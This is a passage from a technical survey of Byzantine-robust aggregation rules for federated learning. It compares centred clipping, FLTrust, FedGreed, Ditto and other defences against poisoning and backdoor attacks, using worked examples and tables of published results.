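Clipping limits each client's contribution without excluding anyone. The simplest form is a norm bound, in which the server caps the length of every update at τ. With n clients, each can then contribute at most τ/n to the average, so one phone among thousands has little influence, but one client among seven still has a lot. In the seven-client example, a cap of 1.5 shortens clients 6 and 7's updates from 6.1 to 1.5, and the average becomes (0.27, 0.76).

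A norm bound measures length from zero, so it shortens a large honest update as readily as a malicious one. Centred clipping measures from a guess v at the right answer, usually the result of the previous round:

result = v + average over all clients of (V_i − v) · min(1, τ / ‖V_i − v‖)

Suppose the guess is (1, 1) and τ = 1. Clients 1 to 5 are within 1 of the guess, so the server leaves their differences unchanged, and these cancel out. Clients 6 and 7 are 7 away, so the server shortens each of their differences to (−1, 0). The result is (0.71, 1). If the server repeats the step, using each result as the next guess, it settles at (0.6, 1). These results would be the same if clients 6 and 7 sent −600 instead of −6.

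The radius τ determines how much they count for:

| Radius τ | First parameter after repeated clipping |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 or more | −1, the plain average |

The right answer is 1 if clients 6 and 7 are attackers, which calls for a small radius τ, and −1 if they are clinics, which calls for a radius of 5. By choosing τ, the server in effect chooses between the two explanations. Centred clipping never removes a minority's influence entirely, but at small radii the update still does not point in the clinics' direction.

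In the two tests on non-IID digit data, centred clipping nearly matched plain averaging. Under the copying attack it scored 91.5%, or 92.6% with bucketing. Based on these results, Karimireddy and colleagues recommended it for practical use. They set the clipping radius τ to 10/(1 − β) throughout, which is 100 for β = 0.9. With a radius this large, the rule may have clipped few honest updates and probably behaved much like averaging, which also did well in both tests. They consider how to adapt the radius automatically an important open problem.

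Farhadkhani and colleagues are more sceptical. The original guarantee for centred clipping holds only if the server knows the variance of the honest gradients and starts from a guess with a known error, and if fewer than about 10% of clients are attackers.

### The bias of clipping

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues showed that centred clipping is equivalent to a much older method, the Huber estimator. The Huber estimator picks the point with the smallest total penalty over all the updates. Each update's penalty grows with the square of its distance from that point up to the clipping radius τ, and in proportion to the distance beyond τ. The estimator therefore behaves like the average for nearby updates and like the geometric median for distant ones. Wang and colleagues used the equivalence to prove that centred clipping can withstand any share of attackers below a half, if the server sets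 τ well.

It also explains a bias. A distant update keeps pulling with a fixed strength, so if the attackers are all on one side, the result shifts toward them even when the server starts from the correct answer. With the radius used in their analysis, the squared error in this case is

f/(n − 2f) · (spread of the honest updates)

The bias therefore grows with both heterogeneity and the number of attackers, and it can build up over many rounds. In the seven-client example, the formula corresponds to a radius of 0.5 and a result of 0.8. But the factor f/(n − 2f) is also the smallest possible κ for any rule, so no other rule could guarantee a smaller bias in the worst case. A rule can do better only in easier cases, such as when the attackers' updates are so far from the rest that the server can safely ignore them.

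Wang and colleagues designed their own rule for those cases. Their truncated loss stops growing beyond a radius τ, so an update farther away than that has no effect on the result. In the seven-client example, with a guess of (1, 1) and a radius of 1, the result stays at (1, 1). The rule therefore still discards updates from clinics outside the radius, which the server estimates from the median and the typical deviation from it.

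They tested the rules on digits with 20 clients, six of them Byzantine, after sorting half of the training data by class. Bit flipping means that attackers send updates with the sign reversed:

| Rule | Bit flipping | A Little Is Enough | Copying attack | Worst of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber (centred clipping) | 9.8% | 95.1% | 96.3% | 9.8% |
| Truncated loss | 95.4% | 93.4% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
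| Median of each parameter | 91.1% | 92.7% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Geometric median | 9.6% | 92.3% | 94.2% | 9.6% |

The truncated loss has by far the best worst case, because each of the other rules fails badly against at least one attack or loses several points to it. But Huber does slightly better against attackers who stay close to the honest updates. It keeps all the honest information, while the truncated loss may drop some honest clients along with the attackers. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, where the worst accuracy with four attackers among 25 clients was about 68% for the truncated loss and 42% for Huber.

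Wang and colleagues prove the same bound on κ for both rules, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either. For 20 clients with f = 4, the bound is 4.0, which is between the bounds for the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum.

### Adding a second test to distance

Two methods from 2025 keep the idea of comparing updates but look for a second sign of trouble.

One is SpectralKrum, by Tripathi and colleagues. The server uses the last 50 combined updates to find up to 50 directions in which the model has recently moved, and describes each new update by its position along them. It runs a version of Multi-Krum on these short descriptions, drops any selected update that lies too far outside the directions, and averages the rest.

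In their CIFAR-10 tests on very uneven data, mentioned earlier, the server drew ten clients per round, two of them Byzantine. The figures below are accuracies averaged over all rounds of training, so they are lower than final accuracies would be:

| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Attack designed against spectral defences | Average over all seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8% | 27.3% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
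| SpectralKrum | 44.5% | 39.0% | 49.7% | 46.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.4% | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 55.8% | 45.2% | 52.4% |
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 57.1% | 39.6% | 53.1% |

SpectralKrum scores 20 points higher than Krum, but Multi-Krum scores 24 points higher, so most of the improvement probably comes from averaging several clients' updates, which partly fixes Krum's problem of picking a single unrepresentative one. SpectralKrum's advantage over the geometric median appears under the attack designed to fool spectral defences, where Multi-Krum also does well.

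Even with no attackers, SpectralKrum trails Multi-Krum by seven points, possibly because the server sets its threshold from past combined updates. These vary less than individual clients' updates, so an honest client's update may exceed the threshold. The history may also make the second failure worse. If the server has been discarding a minority's updates, the history lacks their directions, and the minority's next updates will look suspicious as a result. SpectralKrum took about 1.3 seconds per round on a model with only about 10,000 parameters, compared with 8 milliseconds for Multi-Krum.

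ProDiGy, by Ergisi and colleagues, treats both distance and excessive closeness as suspicious. Each client gets a score with two parts:

- The proximity score is high if the update is close to others, but it ignores the f − 1 nearest and the f farthest neighbours. Attackers cannot raise it just by resembling one another.
- The dissimilarity score measures how much the update and its f − 1 nearest neighbours vary relative to the length of their average. A group of near-copies scores close to zero.

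The server multiplies the two scores, drops the f clients with the lowest products and averages the rest, weighted by their scores. In the seven-client example with f = 2, clients 6 and 7 sent identical updates, so their dissimilarity is zero and the server drops both. The rule would treat two clinics with similar patients the same way as two colluding attackers, much as FoolsGold would.

The method does well against collusion. On the very uneven CIFAR-10 split with ten clients, three of them Byzantine, it scored 66.1% under the A Little Is Enough attack, while five other rules scored between 10% and 24% even with mixing. On the FEMNIST handwriting data with 100 clients and 30 attackers, it scored 87.5%, while the others scored between 4% and 22%.

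ProDiGy is weakest when attackers reverse the sign of their own updates. Attackers who do this separately are no more alike than honest clients are, so its second score does not expose them. On the same FEMNIST task, with momentum, ProDiGy reached 79.2% and plain averaging 87.3%. Ergisi and colleagues suggest that averaging does better because the honest majority outweighs the reversed updates, while a filter sometimes keeps a reversed update and drops an honest one. In one round on CIFAR-10, they found an attacker that was closer to an honest client than another honest client was.

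ProDiGy also loses accuracy without an attack when clients use momentum and take several local steps. In that setting, it scored 66.2% on uneven CIFAR-10 data, compared with 69.9% for plain averaging and about 77% for the median with mixing. It has no proof of robustness yet, and it needs a good estimate of f.

### Making honest updates alike at the source

The weighted-loss method changes what honest clients compute, so that their updates differ less before the server receives them. Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues designed it for label skew, where clients' data differ only in the mix of classes (*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, 2025).

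All clients first agree on a target mixture of classes. Each client then multiplies the loss on every example by

(target share of its class) / (client's own share of its class)

Suppose the target is one third each for cats, trucks and frogs, and a client has 60% cats, 30% trucks and 10% frogs. The client weights its cats by 0.56, its trucks by 1.11 and its frogs by 3.33. Its gradient is then approximately what it would have been on an even mixture. When every client does this, their gradients become nearly equal, so G² falls and every guarantee that depends on it improves.

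In principle this repairs both failures, because any honest update is now representative and a client with many frog images no longer looks like an outlier. It also adds almost no computation and works with any rule.

Erbani and colleagues tested it with 17 clients, four rules and five attacks. The table gives accuracy on uneven splits (α = 0.3), averaged over the rules, the attacks and the course of training. Purchase100 is a set of shopping records in 100 classes:

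| Dataset and attackers | Rule alone | Mixing | Weighted loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, f = 6 | 41.2% | 54.2% | 70.8% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10, f = 2 | 51.9% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, f = 6 | 24.5% | 32.5% | 38.9% | 49.0% |
| Purchase100, f = 2 | 62.2% | 69.6% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Purchase100, f = 6 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 43.6% | 52.6% |

The weighted loss helps most when there are many attackers. With two attackers on Purchase100, it does worse than mixing, and adding it to mixing lowers accuracy by more than five points. This is probably because the dataset has 100 classes and is split unevenly, so many clients have few or no examples of some classes. Large weights on a few examples make the gradient noisy, and weighting can't make up for missing classes.

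The method needs a target, which the server may know from public statistics or the clients may agree on. Otherwise the clients have to report their class shares, which reveals something about their data and lets attackers lie. Erbani and colleagues tested the most damaging lie, in which every attacker claims to hold only the rarest class, while the server took the geometric median of the reports as a defence. With six attackers on Fashion-MNIST, the score with the weighted loss fell from 70.8% to 64.9%, still well above mixing. With eight attackers on CIFAR-10, it fell to 16.3%, below the 22.5% that mixing alone achieved.

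The weights also correct only for how often each class occurs. They don't correct for two scanners that render the same tumour differently, or for the low oxygen readings of healthy patients at the mountain clinics. Even if the clinics and the five hospitals had the same proportion of ill patients, so that all the weights were 1, the clinics' updates and the hospitals' updates would still push the first parameter in opposite directions.

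## What other evidence can tell an unusual honest client from an attacker?

The server cannot tell from one round of updates whether clients 6 and 7 are attackers or mountain clinics, so it needs other evidence. Researchers have tried data that the server trusts, the losses that clients report, and each client's record over earlier rounds. Trusted data comes closest to answering the question, but only if it covers people like those the unusual client serves.

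A more sophisticated analysis of the same updates adds no evidence. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, estimate the probability that each client is honest. Their method doesn't require the server to guess f, and it can handle clients that attack only in some rounds. But it calculates the probability from the update's distance to a weighted average of the same round's updates, so an honest clinic whose update is far from that average still looks dishonest.

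### Comparing each update with the server's own

In FLTrust, the server collects a small clean dataset for the task, typically 100 examples. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, describe each round as follows:

1. The server trains the current model on its trusted examples, as a client would, and obtains its own update.
2. It gives each client a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the client's update and its own. The score is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Updates that point further away also get 0.
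3. It rescales every client's update to the length of its own.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

The server leaves its own update out of the average, because 100 examples are too few to learn much from. On handwritten digits, a model trained on them alone reached 79% accuracy, against 95% with FLTrust. The trusted data only has to give a rough direction, and the model learns the rest from the clients. Honest clients need not be a majority, because the server does not judge an update by how many others agree with it.

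On CIFAR-10, FLTrust reached 82% accuracy without an attack, two points below plain averaging. With 20% malicious clients, it reached at least 80% under every untargeted attack tested, including one designed to defeat it, while the trimmed mean fell as low as 28% and the median as low as 18%. The clients' data was only moderately uneven, with about half of each client's images from one class.

What happens to the mountain clinics depends on the server's data. This table applies FLTrust to the seven updates with three different sets of trusted patients:

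| Trusted patients | Server's own update | Clients with any weight | Combined update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near sea level only | (1, 1) | 1 to 5 | (1.00, 0.99) |
| Same mix as the seven clients | (−1, 1) | 3, 4, 6 and 7 | (−1.11, 0.35) |
| Mountains only | (−6, 1) | 6 and 7 | (−6, 1) |

If clients 6 and 7 are attackers, the sea-level data gives the right answer. If they are clinics, the mixed data gives nearly the right value for the first parameter, which no rule that discards distant updates achieved. So trusted data can separate the two cases, but only if the server already knows that the model should serve mountain patients and has some of their records. With only sea-level data, the server rejects the clinics just as Krum does.

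In practice the trusted data may well miss such groups. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had its employees type with Gboard to create a dataset of this kind, and employees of one technology company probably type more like one another than like a teenager in Glasgow.

Cao and colleagues tested a related problem by filling the trusted set with too many images of one class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy changed as follows:

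| Share of trusted images from one class | No attack | Attack designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 82% | 80% |
| 20% | 82% | 80% |
| 40% | 82% | 73% |
| 60% | 79% | 32% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% |

The method tolerates a fair amount of imbalance in the trusted set, then fails completely. When one class makes up 60% of the set, the server has only about four images of each remaining class. A trusted set that lacks a small group poses a different problem. If it contained no frogs, a client with only frog pictures might get a trust score near zero, and most of the loss would not show up in overall accuracy.

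The proof assumes that every client's data and the server's data come from the same distribution, so it does not cover this case either. Its error bound also grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to trusted examples. For a million parameters and 100 examples, that factor is 100.

### Testing each model on the server's data

The server can also test each client's model on trusted data. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) starts with the model that has the lowest loss on this data, then averages in the others in order of increasing loss, stopping as soon as the average's loss no longer falls. This requires no estimate of f. In principle, one honest client per round is enough, because the starting model does at least as well on the trusted data as that client's model.

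The tests used ten clients, and the table shows results for three attackers on Fashion-MNIST. The figures are accuracies averaged over the rounds after the attack began:

| Rule | Mildly uneven (α = 1), label flipping | Mildly uneven, random noise | Very uneven (α = 0.1), label flipping | Very uneven, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedGreed | 87.3% | 87.7% | 77.8% | 19.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 73.3% | 87.6% | 59.8% | 79.8% |
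| Trimmed mean | 82.3% | 48.2% | 75.5% | 43.7% |
| Plain average | 81.5% | 28.9% | 63.6% | 17.2% |

With mildly uneven data, FedGreed averaged about 83% accuracy when eight of the ten clients were attackers, while no other rule exceeded 10%. When the data was very uneven and the attackers sent random noise, it barely beat plain averaging. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a client with extremely skewed data may make little progress on the trusted set. Its loss there may be no lower than a noisy model's, so the server can choose the noisy model instead. Multi-Krum does better in this case because random noise lies far from the honest updates.

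The server's data was also unusually good. It had 5,000 balanced images, nearly as many as the average client's 6,000. FLTrust needs about 100.

Even with good trusted data, ranking by loss has another weakness. Suppose the trusted patients match the seven clients' mix exactly, and consider only the first parameter, which is now 0. As in the earlier calculation, each client's model is the value that best fits its own data, and the error is the squared distance from that value. On the trusted data, the five hospitals' models have losses between 13.2 and 14.8. The clinics' models have a loss of 35, because most of the trusted patients live near sea level.

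FedGreed starts with client 3's value, 0.8. Averaging in client 5's value, 0.9, raises the loss, so the server stops and applies 0.8, which increases the loss from its initial 11 to 13.2. If the server had continued, it would have reached the average of all seven models, −1, which has the lowest possible loss, 10. Kritharakis and colleagues describe the aim as choosing the best of all these averages, but their algorithm stops at the first one that brings no improvement. Checking every average would fix this example with a few more loss calculations.

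A companion method shows the same problem more plainly. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) sort the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group and average only the low-loss group. They reason that honest clients do better on trusted data because those clients train on IID or similar data. Unless all the losses are equal, the sorting produces two groups in every round, so the server drops at least one client even when nobody attacks, and in the example it drops the clinics.

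### Asking clients how well the model fits their data

A server without trusted data can ask each client to report the model's loss on the client's own data. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, use these reports in a method called FedLAW, which adjusts the clients' weights during training along with the model. Each round has two exchanges:

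1. The clients send gradients. The server takes a trial step with the current weights and sends the trial model back.
2. Each client returns its loss and a new gradient for the trial model.
3. The server gives each client a score. It takes the client's current weight, adds a term for how well the client's first gradient agrees with the weighted average of the new ones, and subtracts a term for the client's loss.
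4. It keeps a fixed number of clients with the highest scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the real step. No weight may exceed a set cap.

The agreement term helps against attackers who reverse their gradients but report normal losses. Parsa and colleagues found that FedLAW removed these attackers sooner than a version that used losses alone. The second exchange adds communication, but Parsa and colleagues report that FedLAW is more accurate than rival methods for the same number of exchanges.

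The FedLAW experiments used 200 clients, up to 40% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with 40% malicious clients, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy under label flipping, against 62.2% for Bulyan, the best of the other defences. With reversed gradients and more uneven data, it reached 59.4%, against 56.2% for the next-best defence. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, where attackers stay close to the honest average, it only matched the strongest of the other defences.

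These are good results against 80 attackers among 200 clients, since Bulyan's guarantee covers at most 49. But Parsa and colleagues used the grouped split mentioned earlier, which made the test easier for defences because every honest client had others with similar data. A clinic with data unlike any other client's would not have that support.

FedLAW also favours the group of clients that fits together best. In the seven-client example, suppose the server can keep only five clients, with equal weights. Keeping the five hospitals gives an average squared error of 0.02 on the first parameter after the step, while any group of five that includes a clinic has an error above 7. The server therefore keeps the hospitals, and the clinics lose their influence because they disagree with the hospitals and have a high loss.

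An attacker can also lie about its loss, since the server cannot verify it. Parsa and colleagues suggest filtering out abnormally low losses and argue that an attacker's gradient will reveal it over several rounds. An attacker who reports a plausible loss therefore has to keep its gradient plausible too. This limits the damage it can do, but the server still cannot distinguish it from an unusual honest client.

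Researchers have proposed giving more weight to clients with high losses, to make models fairer to people whom the shared model serves badly, but this creates the opposite problem. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) tested such a method on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of the devices training on corrupted labels. Accuracy on the honest devices was 75.1%, compared with 89.7% for plain averaging. A high loss can mean that a client has rare data or that its labels are wrong, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which.

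### Checking a client against its own past

FLDetector, mentioned earlier, judges each client by how closely its updates match the server's predictions. The server bases each prediction on how the model moved since the last round:

predicted update = client's previous update + H · (current model − previous model)

The server uses recent rounds to estimate how updates change when the model changes, and predicts each client's next update from that estimate. It measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual updates, averages it over several rounds, and groups the clients by this average. If one group's averages are clearly higher, the server removes that group and restarts training.

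Checking whether a client's updates change predictably should suit unusual clients better than comparing them with the majority. In the one-parameter example, all the clients' updates change by the same amount when the parameter moves, so the clinics look regular. But an attacker who chooses −6 as a target and keeps to it looks just as regular. Predictable updates are evidence that a client follows a fixed procedure, though the client could have invented its data.

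In the 2025 re-test by Khan and colleagues, FLDetector was perfect on the two simple image datasets but missed every attacker on the FEMNIST handwriting data, the only dataset with natural differences between clients. The results were the same for perturbed images and perturbed labels, and with both FedSGD and FedAvg. FLDetector also removed no honest clients on FEMNIST.

Attackers can also exploit the prediction. In the attack that Khan and colleagues designed to evade FLDetector, each malicious client calculates its own predicted update and shifts it in a harmful direction. The shift is about as large as the usual gap between predicted and actual updates, so the malicious clients' scores look much like the honest ones'.

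Like momentum, FLDetector needs each client's recent history, so Khan and colleagues consider it incompatible with cross-device training, where each phone takes part only occasionally.

### Giving clients separate models

The server has to choose between the hospitals and the clinics only because they share a single model. It could instead cluster clients with similar data and train a separate model for each cluster. In the one-parameter example, the hospitals' model would settle at 1 and the clinics' at −6, and the average error over all seven clients would fall from 10 under plain averaging to about 0.01.

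FLAME also groups clients, but it discards the smaller groups, while this approach gives them their own models. If clients 6 and 7 are attackers, they end up with a bad model of their own and the hospitals' model is unaffected. However, each group learns from less data. The clinics agree with the hospitals on the second parameter, but with fully separate models they could not learn it together. An attacker who imitates the clinics also has far fewer honest clients to outvote, because the clinics' group has only two members.

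Ditto keeps the shared model and adds a personal one for each client. Client k trains its personal model v to minimise

(loss of v on the client's own data) + (λ/2) · ‖v − w‖²

where w is the shared model. The second term pulls the personal model toward the shared one. With λ = 0 the client learns alone, and with a very large λ it simply uses the shared model. The personal model never leaves the device, and the server trains the shared one as before.

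Suppose the server averages all seven updates and the first parameter of the shared model becomes −1. If a client's loss is half the squared distance from its preferred value, the personal models are:

| λ | Hospital that prefers 1 | Clinic that prefers −6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | −5.55 |
| 1 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 2 | −0.33 | −2.67 |

With λ = 0.1, both kinds of client get a model close to what they need, and the hospital does so even if clients 6 and 7 are attackers. This works without identifying who is honest. Ditto aims for a good model for each honest client instead of one good model for everyone, so a wrong guess about an unusual client does less harm.

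The best λ depends on how much a client gains from the others. Li and colleagues derive it for a simple problem in which each client estimates one number. Without attackers it is σ² / (m·τ²), where σ² is the noise in a single example, m is the number of examples per client and τ² measures how much the clients' true values differ. The best λ is therefore smaller, and clients rely less on the shared model, when they have more data or differ more from one another. It is also smaller when attacks are stronger.

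They compared Ditto with a shared model and with purely local training on FEMNIST. The table gives average accuracy on honest devices:

| Model | No attack | 20% of devices with random labels | 80% with random labels | 20% sending oversized malicious updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, plain averaging | 80.4% | 77.3% | 57.4% | 31.4% |
| Local only | 62.8% | 62.0% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| Ditto | 83.4% | 80.2% | 67.2% | 61.3% |

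Ditto beats both alternatives when the shared model is still useful. Under the strongest attack, it does about as well as local training, which attackers cannot affect. Without an attack, it also made accuracy slightly more even across devices, with a standard deviation of 9 points instead of 11. Much of the gain comes from personalisation in general. In a separate run on FEMNIST with half the devices mislabelling their data, fine-tuning the finished shared model on each device reached 73.4% accuracy, against 76.7% for Ditto.

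A personal model still inherits some damage from the shared one. If attackers pushed the shared parameter to −1,000, the personal parameter of the hospital with λ = 0.1 would be about −90. The server can reduce this damage by also clipping updates. When 10% of the devices sent oversized updates, clipping raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3%.

Each device also has to choose λ by testing on its own data, and Li and colleagues assume that the device can tell whether an attack is strong. They did not test backdoors. Personal models don't help a new clinic that wants to use the system before it has any data. It would have to start with the shared model, which lacks whatever the server has left out.

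## When does plain averaging do as well or better?

These defences leave out honest clients to guard against attackers who may not exist, and the model can be much worse as a result. On the most uneven CIFAR-10 split described earlier, a trimmed mean set to withstand four attackers among 16 clients scored 17 points below plain averaging when nobody attacked. A defence is worth using only if attackers could do more damage than it does. Sometimes they can't, because there are too few of them or because of limits on what they can send.

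### Attackers who can only mislabel their data

Suppose the users of a large organisation's email system jointly train a spam filter, and a few hostile users mark spam as ordinary mail. They control the labels, but the email software still computes the gradients. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* proves that averaging can be the better defence against attackers of this kind. Besides standard conditions on the loss and the sampling noise, the theorem assumes that:

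- Mislabelling clients follow the protocol exactly, though any share of their labels may be wrong.
- Every honest client's gradient lies within a distance ξ of the honest average. This ξ plays the role of G, but it bounds the largest distance instead of the average one.
- Every mislabelling client's gradient lies within a distance A of the honest average.

The last assumption rules out Byzantine clients in general, since they can send anything. It holds for mislabelling because a wrong label can change a gradient only so much. In softmax regression, a standard linear classifier, an example with features a contributes this gradient for class k:

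(p_k − y_k) · a

Here p_k is the probability the model gives to class k, and y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. A wrong label moves the 1 to another class, but p_k − y_k stays between −1 and 1, so the whole gradient is still at most twice as long as a. For neural networks the paper doesn't prove that A is bounded, but A stayed bounded in its measurements.

If a share δ of the clients mislabel their data, the average of all the gradients is at most δA from the honest average. A robust rule is at most ρξ away, where ρ is a coefficient like κ that uses the largest honest distance. With up to a third of the clients mislabelling, no rule can have a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ), which is always more than δ. The error that remains after long training has these bounds, with the same constant in front of both:

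averaging: δ²A²

robust rule: ρ²ξ²

Averaging therefore has the smaller error bound whenever A is less than (ρ/δ)ξ. With 20% of clients mislabelling and the best possible aggregation rule, this threshold is 1.67ξ. A can realistically be this small when the honest clients' data are extremely different. If each honest client holds a single class that no other client has, a client with wrong labels is not much further from the honest average than the honest clients are. The paper also proves that, in this case, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller order of error without knowing which clients are honest.

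When A and ξ are about equal, the bounds for three robust rules exceed the bound for averaging by these factors, ignoring constants:

| Share mislabelling | Trimmed mean | FABA | Centred clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 6.3 | 5 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 100 | 3.3 |

These are ratios of worst-case bounds, so we can infer little from them about the difference in accuracy on a real task. The theorem also does not justify averaging when honest clients agree. In the seven-client example, if clients 6 and 7 have mislabelled their data, A is 7 and ξ is about 0.32. Averaging then moves the result by 2, which reverses the update.

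The experimental results are consistent with this. One of ten clients mislabelled its data, either by reversing the ten labels or by choosing the class to which the current model gave the lowest probability. With IID handwritten digits and softmax regression, averaging was clearly the worst rule. When each client held one class, averaging was the best rule on both the digits and CIFAR-10, and the trimmed mean failed on the neural networks.

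Another test on digits varied the Dirichlet parameter α and the share of labels that the attacker flipped. Averaging did better than the robust rules on very uneven splits, at α = 0.01 whatever share of labels was flipped and at α = 0.03 unless all of them were. The robust rules did better on more even splits. In the one-class split, the mislabelling client held the only examples of its class, so the model could not have learned that class under any rule. This probably explains part of the accuracy that every rule lost there.

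The theorem is most useful when the system forces clients to follow the protocol. Google's newest Gboard system nearly does this, because the server computes the gradients itself. A phone can still upload invented typing, which changes the inputs as well as the labels. The theorem does not strictly cover that case, but the argument about bounded gradients probably still applies.

### How many devices an attacker would need

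Most tests of these defences assume that around 20% of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, first set out why this is unrealistic for phones. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million Android devices. They tested plain averaging with far fewer attackers, including some who wrote their updates directly:

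| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% of clients send crafted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call averaging highly robust on this evidence. That description is fair for poisoned data, but crafted updates from one client in 10,000 lowered accuracy by nine or ten points on two of the three datasets. With robust rules, accuracy fell by less than a point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious. Capping the length of each update protected the model as well as the elaborate rules did. Limiting how many examples each client may contribute was also very effective against poisoned data.

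Khan and colleagues made the same argument with a larger federation. They trained a language model on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with each of roughly 300,000 users as a client. An attack by 20% of clients seriously damaged plain averaging, but it would require 60,000 compromised devices. Below 5% the attack had no noticeable effect, and below 2% the measured effect was zero.

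This result is consistent with the proof that one client can dictate the average, partly because the server rarely selects a malicious device. The server drew 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds. If 0.01% of the clients (30 devices) were malicious, an attacker would take part in about one round in 200.

The other reason is the attack Khan and colleagues chose, which pushes the honest average backwards by a limited amount, with versions tailored to get past the trimmed mean, the median and Krum. An attacker who knew the server simply averaged could instead send one enormous update and overwrite the model. With 1% of clients malicious, an attacker would be present in about 40% of rounds. So these results are better evidence for averaging updates of capped length than for averaging with no limit.

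The same percentage of clients can also be a very different number of devices, depending on the size of the network. One client in 10,000 is 100,000 phones for Gboard but only 30 devices in the Stack Overflow federation, which a determined attacker might well be able to control.

### Backdoors

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied untargeted attacks, and Khan and colleagues measured the effect on all inputs. Neither result transfers to backdoors, which need fewer attackers. Every honest client's updates counteract an attempt to ruin the whole model in every round, but they do little to undo a backdoor because hardly any honest client has data containing its trigger.

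Discarding updates can help, depending on the rule. *LiBRA* (2026) compares defences on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel. With Bulyan, the backdoor's success rate began to climb at about round 40 and passed 40% in all three repeats. With Krum, it stayed flat. But Krum is also the rule that never selected the honest clients with pictures of Southwest planes, so it protects against the backdoor but can exclude unusual clients.

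### Four to six hospitals

The scale argument fails for a small federation, where one bad member may be a sixth of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that crafted updates are unlikely there because banks and hospitals sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. But contracts don't prevent faults such as the sideways X-rays.

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight rules on three medical datasets, keeping their natural division among institutions. One dataset has four hospitals, and the other two have six regions or centres. The study used 54,214 training runs with 20 random seeds, and every institution took a turn as the attacker. Many combinations were impossible. For example, four hospitals are too few for Krum and Bulyan to withstand even one attacker. With four hospitals, the trimmed mean is also identical to the median.

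The table compares three rules that give every institution an equal vote. The heart figures are accuracy, the breast-cancer figures measure how well the model ranks patients by survival, and the skin figures average accuracy over the classes. Malkani gives only a range for the robust rules' losses under attack on the last two, so some entries are ranges:

| Rule | Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Breast cancer, 6 regions | Skin lesions, 6 centres |
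|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Average, one attacker | 64.3 | 73.2 | 40.2 |
| Median, no attack | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Median, one attacker | 64.4 | 76.3–77.7 | 38.8–42.1 |
| Centred clipping, no attack | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |
| Centred clipping, one attacker | 65.0 | 79.0–80.4 | 43.9–47.2 |

On the breast-cancer data, the median does 2.8 points worse than plain averaging without an attack and between 3.1 and 4.5 points better with one, so it is worth using only if the chance of an attack is above roughly 40%. Centred clipping does 0.1 points worse without an attack and about six or seven points better with one, so it is worth using even if the chance of an attack is only 2%. On the skin data, the median might not beat plain averaging even under attack.

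Discarding updates did worse than plain averaging in one case that is not visible in averages over all the attacks. When an attacker in the heart federation sent the honest average shifted by one standard deviation in every parameter, the worst-served honest hospital lost 0.3 points with plain averaging and 9.5 points with the median.

Malkani also ran each experiment without the attacking institution. One centre holds 53% of the skin images, and when it attacked, the median's score fell by 11.3 points. Losing the centre's honest data accounted for 7.5 of those points and the attack itself for only 3.8. When the median was weighted by the number of images, the attack lowered the score by 25.1 points, because a centre with more than half the weight decides the weighted median alone. Malkani recommends either centred clipping with equal votes or rules that apply the weights only after choosing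 which values or updates to keep.

### What privacy adds to the cost

Secure aggregation works well with plain averaging because the server needs only the sum of the updates. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks random to the server, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. In the seven-client example, the server would learn only that the updates add up to (−7, 7). It could not tell that two clients were far from the rest, because the total would be the same if every client had sent (−1, 1).

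The geometric median needs only a few such sums, but most other rules need individual updates in some form. One solution uses two servers that do not collude. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original and sends one part to each server.

The two servers can add and subtract concealed numbers without exchanging messages, but they must communicate to multiply them, and comparing them takes even more work. Earlier private systems therefore chose distance-based rules, which compare only the computed distances, while the median and the trimmed mean compare clients' values for every model parameter.

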